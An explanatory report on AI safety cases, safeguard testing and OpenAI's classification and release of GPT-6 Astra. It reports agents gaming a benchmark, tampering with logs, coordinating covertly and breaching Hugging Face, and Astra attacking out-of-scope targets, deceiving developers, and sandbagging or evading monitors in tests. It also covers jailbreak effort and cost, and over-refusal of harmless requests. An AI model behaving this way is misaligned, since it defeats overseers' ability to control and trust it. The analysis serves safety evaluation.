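OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they apply before the company starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star," so it does not claim that its current documents meet the full standard.

According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover three technical subjects: alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, OpenAI's staff should look for flawed training tasks that reward a model for cheating. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what the company's agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

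The guidelines also set up checks on the people running the training. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of these reviewers can veto the run.

During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

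OpenAI had reason to make dissent formal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the company's models escaped their test environment. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If the training team has to answer a written dissent, it can't ignore it, although its reply could still be superficial. The veto matters more, because a reviewer who finds the reply unconvincing can stop the run.

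McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that an organization has control only if someone in it can notice that things have gone badly wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and undo the damage, and would lose something by staying silent. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this standard. They assign the veto to specific posts, and 卜 reports that the leader of a run is accountable for its safety case in performance reviews. But the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants the run to continue. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the case and auditors enough access to check it, but only the senior reviewers hold the veto.

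McKee also asks for a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's two-week pause in August showed that the company can halt training, but not that one reviewer could do so over the others' objections.

The automatic pause may also fail to stop a run that someone is already investigating. In the September 20 incident, a person began checking soon after the alert, yet the job kept running for more than two hours. A rule that pauses a run only when nobody acknowledges the alert might not have stopped it. A safer rule would pause the run until someone had finished investigating, though false alarms would cause more interruptions. OpenAI's newer central stop control helps only after somebody orders a stop.

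### Cases written to reach a conclusion

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release a system, so its staff may look for evidence that supports release and explain away the rest. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

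In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. An official inquiry found that many people who worked on the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is convincing only if the evidence can change the decision. As a precaution, developers can write down before testing which results would defeat each claim. In the biology example, with the other figures unchanged, the case fails if monitoring catches fewer than about 85 percent of the attackers who get past the filters. A developer that had published this number beforehand would find it hard to treat a result of 70 percent as good enough.

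Another precaution is to have someone argue against the safety case, as OpenAI's dissent does. Some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read a full "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. These are reasons to be careful about borrowing the term, but they don't show that written opposition is useless. There is little direct evidence either way. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think they do.

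### Intentions that nobody can demonstrate

The trustworthiness argument has a more basic problem, which is that researchers can't yet verify what a model is trying to do. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a 2025 Anthropic commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that the company had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. The commitment placed the burden of proof on the developer but did not provide a way to verify a model's goals.

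Better test results alone do not show that a system is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used a training method to cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. The improvement is useful, but some of it could come from the model getting better at recognizing tests. Even if the real rate were 0.5 percent, a system that met 10,000 comparable situations a day would scheme in 50 of them.

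A developer can avoid relying on the model's good intentions by arguing that the safeguards would work even if the model were trying to cause harm. This argument is strongest when the model has few permissions and its actions are easy to reverse. It becomes harder to make as the model gets better at finding flaws in the safeguards, and as employees give it more access so that it can do more useful work.

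Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that safety cases should not set the pace of AI development because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with the reviewers' approval. He adds that a check on deployment may come too late, since someone could steal a model, or the methods for building it, before its developer asks to release it.

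His first claim seems too broad when applied to misuse. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers and offers it to a few known users, outsiders can test many of the claims that the safety case depends on. His objection is much stronger for a highly capable model that might pursue goals of its own. Buhl and colleagues accept that developers don't yet know how to assure the safety of sufficiently advanced systems, and conclude that companies should not deploy such systems until they do. Westover doubts that companies would follow this rule under commercial pressure.

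He would prefer limits that don't depend on judging each model, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. An inspector could check a model's age far more easily than its intentions. But the delay would apply equally to safe and dangerous models, and waiting six months would not make a dangerous model safe.

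## Testing whether the safeguards are strong enough

A safety case that relies on safeguards needs evidence for claims such as "filters stop 90 percent of attackers." Developers get this evidence by having people attack the safeguards. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recommends that a developer first write down what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests and decides whether all of this is enough. The institute also wants outsiders to collect the evidence or check it.

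### Five layers of protection

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can put five layers between a dangerous capability and harm.

| Layer | What it should stop | How to test it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Plain requests for dangerous help | Send harmful requests, both plain and disguised | The model answers a disguised request, or someone removes the refusals by fine-tuning |
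| Filters on inputs and outputs | Disguised requests, and harmful answers the model gives anyway | Red-team attacks, plus ordinary traffic to count false alarms | An attacker finds a disguise the filter doesn't recognize |
| Account checks and tiered access | Unvetted people using less restricted versions | Apply under false identities and audit approved customers | Someone steals an account, or an approved user turns malicious |
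| Monitoring and bans | Persistent attackers, whose attempts form a pattern | Run simulated attackers and time the response | The attacker learns enough before the ban, or returns under another name |
| Security of the weights | Theft of the model | Simulated break-ins and outside audits | An insider or a well-funded intruder copies the file |

Refusal training does little against determined people. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break a protected model. The prompts drew harmful answers from a model without safety training about 16 percent of the time, and from one with refusal training about 14 percent of the time. A filter on inputs cut the figure to 2 percent, and adding a filter on outputs cut it to 0.5 percent. The rate without safety training was probably only 16 percent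 because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful.

Testing every layer at once is often impractical. An account ban, for instance, would stop a red-teamer before they learned much about the filters. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes testing the layers separately and combining the results to estimate how much the layers together slow an attacker down. But someone should still attack the finished product. In Anthropic's test, one apparently successful attack came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

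### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are language models that it trains to recognize dangerous conversations. Another model writes the training examples to fit a "constitution," a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. One filter reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

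The filters are mainly meant to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. A novice making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a method that works on only one question is much less useful.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and estimate that 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per successful report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six.

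The prototype's protection seemed strong, but it also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked 95 percent of automated attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, compared with 14 percent for a model without classifiers. But the bounty hunters had not attacked that version, so the experiment didn't show that one system could both withstand skilled people and rarely refuse ordinary requests.

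*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to showing this. In its newest system, a detector that uses very little compute monitors the protected model's internal activity and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a full classifier, which checks each answer together with the question. The table compares this system with three earlier designs. A "high-risk" vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the usual detail.

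| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal detector, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions. The system clearly uses less computing power, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. At the oldest system's rate of failure, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table,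 using automated tools and a great deal of effort, although the bounty had found no attack that got that system to answer every question in full detail.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

In the earlier example of misuse, safeguards had to remove 97.5 percent of the uplift, which leaves room for a failure rate of 2.5 percent. Suppose testers attack the safeguards *n* times and never succeed. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, by setting this probability to 5 percent:

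(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is approximately −ln(0.05). With 120 clean tests, the failure rate is probably below 3/120, or 2.5 percent. Supporting a rate below 0.25 percent would take 1,200 clean tests. If one test fails, the developer needs about 190 tests in total, instead of 120, to support the 2.5 percent figure.

The calculation overstates how safe a system is, partly because red-team tests are rarely independent. If 120 tests consist of six ideas, each reworded 20 times, they may provide little more information than six tests. Six tests with no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 39 percent.

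Real attackers also choose their methods, learn from each failure and try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in November 2026 that a single jailbreak attempt seeking chemical weapons help had a 5.7 percent chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent, which is below 2.5 percent, but an attacker would still have about an even chance within 49 attempts.

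The most serious problem is that an attacker can reuse a successful method. Red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newest classifier system in 198,000 attempts, but the safeguards might fail nearly every time against an attacker who already knows how to exploit it. The failure rate per attempt is useful for comparing versions of a filter, but a safety case needs an estimate of how many attackers will get through.

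### How much effort a bypass takes

A better measure is how long a skilled person needs to find a universal jailbreak, because the AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found one in every system it had tested. In biology tests of two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

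Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls the time needed to break a model's safeguards "a pretty rough metric," and his team's results vary widely even among recent models. Some developers' models took 30 minutes to break and others took five hours. On one model, the team needed about five hours to break the biological safeguards but about 10 minutes to break those for other harmful subjects. A strong result in biology is therefore little evidence about cybersecurity, even for the same model. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment in them, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

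Testers can also measure safeguards by how much money it takes to break them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. An attacker could break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and Grok's cyber safeguards for $24. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and skilled people found ten times as many jailbreaks in some models. A group planning a mass-casualty attack could afford $14,000, so that result mainly rules out casual misuse.

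To estimate risk from the effort needed to bypass safeguards, a developer has to estimate how long attackers would keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the AI Security Institute wrote with outside researchers, proposes an "uplift model" for estimating this risk. Like the earlier misuse calculation, the model compares the risk with and without the AI system, but it also includes the time that safeguards add to an attacker's work.

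Suppose that, of 100 attackers, 70 would give up on a jailbreak within five hours, another 20 within 50 hours and another eight within 500 hours, and two would never give up. Safeguards that take each attacker seven hours to break would stop 70 percent of them, and safeguards that take 100 hours would stop 90 percent. To stop at least 97.5 percent, the safeguards would have to hold for 500 hours. The answer depends on the figures for persistence, which are invented here. Real figures would be hard to get, but intelligence agencies can at least examine and dispute them.

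### Speed of repair

Safeguards can become much easier to bypass once someone publishes a method. The institute's 10-minute bypass used a publicly known vulnerability, whereas the seven-hour one required a new method. Developers therefore also need to find and repair flaws quickly.

Suppose a new bypass becomes public every 60 days and the developer takes three days to block it. Even if the safeguards work perfectly the rest of the time, they can be bypassed 5 percent of the time, twice the 2.5 percent allowance. Blocking each bypass within 36 hours would meet the allowance. Attackers may rush to use a bypass while it works, which would make the danger greater than these percentages indicate, though someone who needs weeks of help with laboratory work gains less from a short gap.

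Developers can measure repair time by having red-teamers report a working bypass and recording when it stops working. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep looking for new jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence. It also aims to make its own red team better at finding them than all its bounty participants together. Outside testing still adds a lot. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

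Flaws take longer to fix when companies and researchers disagree about how serious they are. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes inconsistent reporting channels, confidentiality agreements that suppress publication, and companies with an incentive to play down what researchers find. Even Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, reports that companies contest severity. A common scale could reduce these disputes. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed one that rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to use.

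### Legitimate work that safeguards block

A model that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests, so testers also have to measure how often models refuse harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

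Even a low refusal rate can block many harmless requests. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the 0.05 percent refusal rate of Anthropic's newest system would mean 5,000 refusals a day. If ten of the 10 million requests came from attackers and the filter caught nine, more than 99.8 percent of the refusals would be of harmless requests.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. If biologists send 0.5 percent of all requests and receive nearly all the false alarms, a filter with an average false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent blocks about one in ten of their requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. Developers should therefore report false alarms separately for the professions most likely to trigger them.

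Exempting vetted users, as Anthropic does, reduces this problem but makes the account checks more important. A stricter filter can also weaken protection indirectly if it frustrates many researchers into moving to a competitor's model with poor safeguards.

### Protecting the weights and RAND's security levels

The other layers offer little protection once someone has stolen the weights, so security needs a standard of its own. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop:

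- **Level 1:** amateurs
- **Level 2:** skilled individuals looking for easy opportunities
- **Level 3:** organized criminal groups and insiders
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
- **Level 5:** those agencies' highest-priority operations

Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft once a model can help make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that can help with novel weapons or automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at Level 4. For models that automate AI research, it also recommends guarding against malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. Google uses Levels 2 to 4 as reference points. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google does not specify the measures for each level because it expects them to change.

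Testing becomes harder at each level. A developer can hire intruders who work much as a criminal group would, but no contractor can imitate a state that spends years on an operation and recruits employees as spies. If hired intruders fail to break in, their failure is therefore much better evidence that the safeguards meet Level 3 than that they meet Level 5.

A list of good practices is even weaker evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's 2025 framework for listing principles such as multi-factor authentication, which don't let outsiders judge how secure the company is. The paper asks instead for statements that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to name the attackers their security should stop, which gives auditors something specific to check.

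### Why hosted safeguards don't carry over to downloadable weights

People who download the weights, like those who steal them, can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer also can't fix a flaw in copies it doesn't control, so a single bypass may work on them indefinitely.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, were weak. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field FAR.AI tested, and a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

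A developer therefore can't use tests of its hosted service to justify publishing the weights. Artificial Analysis tests downloadable models without outside filters because a motivated attacker would run them that way. A stricter test would also let red-teamers fine-tune the model. The AI Security Institute mentions early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some harmful skills by removing certain training data, but it isn't clear how well this works in practice. Without such a method, the safety case for publishing the weights has to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

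Safeguards on hosted models can still give defenders time to repair software and prepare for attacks before similar capabilities become widely available. The AI Security Institute found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is shrinking, having been six to ten months through most of 2025.

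### Evidence about what a model tends to do

The tests so far concern people who misuse a model, but a developer also needs evidence about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do unasked. Testers can measure this by giving an agent ordinary work and counting how often it breaks the rules. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios.

Some of the clearest evidence has come from accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. In October, it also published a study of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack on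 a software supply chain.

Incidents like these prove that a model can behave badly under some conditions, but good behavior in tests is much weaker evidence that a model will behave well in use. A filter works the same way in a test as in use, whereas a model may recognize a test and behave differently. If it does, the 3/n calculation is invalid, because even a million clean tests would show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

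Rare misbehavior is hard to rule out even when a model isn't deceptive. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, testers would need about 300,000 realistic trials with no misbehavior. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that a scheming model could deliberately misbehave so rarely that no test would catch it.

Anthropic warns that the most capable systems may themselves do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Its policy therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point, including a careful check of whether AI systems have manipulated the results.

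## A worked case: how OpenAI classified and released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took less than four weeks to classify GPT-6 Astra and release it. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3. Outsiders can check much of the company's reasoning because it published a long system card that includes results from external testers.

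### The Hugging Face incident

Many of Astra's safeguards were a response to the July breach of Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. An internal research prototype was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model proves its success by retrieving hidden text called a flag.

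Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, independently investigated how the agents behaved. According to Greenblatt's summary of their work (2026), the agents developed a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate isolated environments took part between July 7 and 13 and coordinated on an unauthorized message board. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so their account is not exhaustive.

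Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) traces the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach to May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, its main failure was not applying equivalent safeguards to its research models.

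### Pauses before the release

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On August 7, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI acted before it was sure of Astra's classification, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

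The two-week pause in reinforcement learning included some of Astra's training. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

Mowshowitz doubts that such pauses achieve much. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, he points out that OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28 and was using a large group of its agents on a mathematics problem four days later. If a few days of training can produce a model well ahead of Astra, a two-week delay does little to slow development. OpenAI still used the August pause for useful security work, such as isolating risky workloads from the internet.

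### The evidence for a Critical rating

A model qualifies for a Critical rating if it can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Astra's most striking score, 100 percent on ExploitBench, is also its least informative. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different old flaw that it recalled. Even an uncontaminated score would not meet the first condition, which concerns unknown flaws.

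OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using much less text. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. The newer test provides better evidence, but it covers only one piece of software.

The expert assessments came closest to testing the condition. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. In a separate test on a hardened operating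 system, it took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of testers may have used different targets and allowed different amounts of effort. OpenAI hasn't named its targets because some may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't compare the targets.

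There is direct evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance. Whether it can do so in "many" systems that count as "hardened" is for OpenAI to judge. The public evidence for the condition about attack strategies is weaker. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but the published results don't show whether its strategies were new.

Mowshowitz agrees with the Critical rating. These gaps do little to weaken it, because rating Astra too high would only have led to unnecessary safeguards. They would matter much more if OpenAI had used the same evidence to argue that Astra was below the threshold.

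### Safeguards against misuse

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the comparison favors Astra. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

The test covered only the model's own refusals. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past those refusals within eight attempts. Mowshowitz concludes that anyone determined to jailbreak Astra will succeed, and that the real defense is the monitoring around it.

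That outer layer starts with a fast classifier that screens for cyber and biological subjects. It passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which can block the answer. Other detectors monitor Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer while the system checks it. For accounts that seem risky, OpenAI switches Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses most dual-use cyber requests.

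Four private red-teaming companies attacked the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. Those searches had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outside attackers would not have. The results suggest that jailbreaks are hard to find, but OpenAI expects some universal ones to remain.

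### Restricted access to cyber work

OpenAI does not let ordinary users do large-scale vulnerability research with Astra or use it to combine several exploits into one attack. It first opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, the Daybreak program's tier for vetted defenders. Individual members must turn on stronger account security.

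Vetted access greatly increases the share of cybersecurity requests that Astra completes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, under standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission on their own systems, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Daybreak Blue still has limits. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

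These figures show that the restrictions affect what users can do, and also how valuable a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts. The system card describes the identity checks but doesn't estimate how often they fail, so readers have to trust OpenAI on this part of the argument. In November, OpenAI added another specialized version, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes as an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope.

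### Safeguards against unauthorized action

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack systems on its own initiative, since the prototype had done so in July. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag as bait (a *honeypot*) in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's September 1 announcement, Sol went after the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

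OpenAI has published several figures for Sol. The system card gives 55.4 percent, and a later run of an updated test produced 59.6 percent. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent for a test it describes in similar terms. Astra's result is zero each time, so the differences don't change the comparison, but an auditor should ask OpenAI to explain them.

Astra also did better than Sol in other tests of how it behaves.

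| Behavior | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around an automated reviewer that has refused an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Does something a user would strongly object to, in simulated staff coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

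The AI Security Institute got a much less reassuring result when it simulated a difficult cyber test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra attacked targets outside the task. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, and in some runs it invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the institute stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

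Greenblatt thinks the sudden fall from high rates to almost zero is a sign that OpenAI fixed specific behaviors and left the underlying drives in place. OpenAI replies that it did not build training environments to target the honeypot test. It penalized cheating on other tasks and used the test to check whether the effect of that training carried over. The institute's result suggests that it did so only partly, because a similar temptation in a new setting still produced attacks.

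Mowshowitz goes further and finds the score of zero alarming. He would have welcomed a drop of 50 to 75 percent, but he thinks a model that never misbehaves in the honeypot test may have learned to recognize when it would be caught. One critic objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news. The objection is partly fair, since a well-behaved model would also score zero. But the test can't distinguish a trustworthy model from one that behaves well to avoid being caught, and Astra shows many signs of recognizing when it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned it might be in a test in half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

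OpenAI's second layer of defense is monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. During training and evaluation, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

A similar system covers most public use of Astra with tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions while the model works, so harm can occur before the system intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, the system can send an alert but can't stop the conversation, because it can't link one request to the next.

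### The fall in monitorability

Much of this monitoring depends on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less *monitorable* than that of earlier models, meaning that a monitor is less able to use it to detect misbehavior.

Astra often needs less written reasoning than Sol. The AI Security Institute found that, without writing down any steps, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve ones that take 3.6 minutes. Contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. Astra can also control its written reasoning better. When OpenAI told the models to reason in a particular way, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol.

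Monitors that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack on the honeypot when OpenAI ordered the model to attack it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a harmful plan that required long thought would probably leave traces. But when OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems in tests, the model sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert in the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice.

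The results on sandbagging are more worrying for anyone who classifies models. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

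The Critical rating for cybersecurity still holds despite this problem, because Astra demonstrated the ability. The risk of error is greater for the findings that rest on low scores. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI research, but a model that hid its ability could produce the same results. There is no evidence that Astra hid its ability in those tests, but OpenAI could not have relied on its monitors to detect it.

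The fall in monitorability also weakens the evidence about behavior. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the model's chain of thought. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but some of that improvement could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding every task in which either model mentioned being tested, but that check can't correct for thoughts the models never wrote down.

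### OpenAI's case and its critics

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For misuse, it makes a control argument based on refusals, filters and restricted access, which is directly supported by tests that outsiders took part in. The weakest points are the identity checks and the lack of a published figure for the remaining risk.

For unauthorized action, OpenAI relies mainly on a trustworthiness argument, with the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the troubling results on monitoring come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade detection, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also wants to give defenders strong cyber tools before attackers have them.

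In reply, the newsletter Transformer argues that releasing Astra was irresponsible and that the evidence for its alignment is questionable, because the model often recognizes tests and can hide its reasoning. Some OpenAI staff share part of this concern. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, described monitorability as a core part of the company's strategy "that has no good substitute now." Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, promised to hold off on further scaling if the ability to monitor alignment fell below a certain level, but did not specify the level. Transformer does credit OpenAI with publishing unflattering results and letting its employees speak openly.

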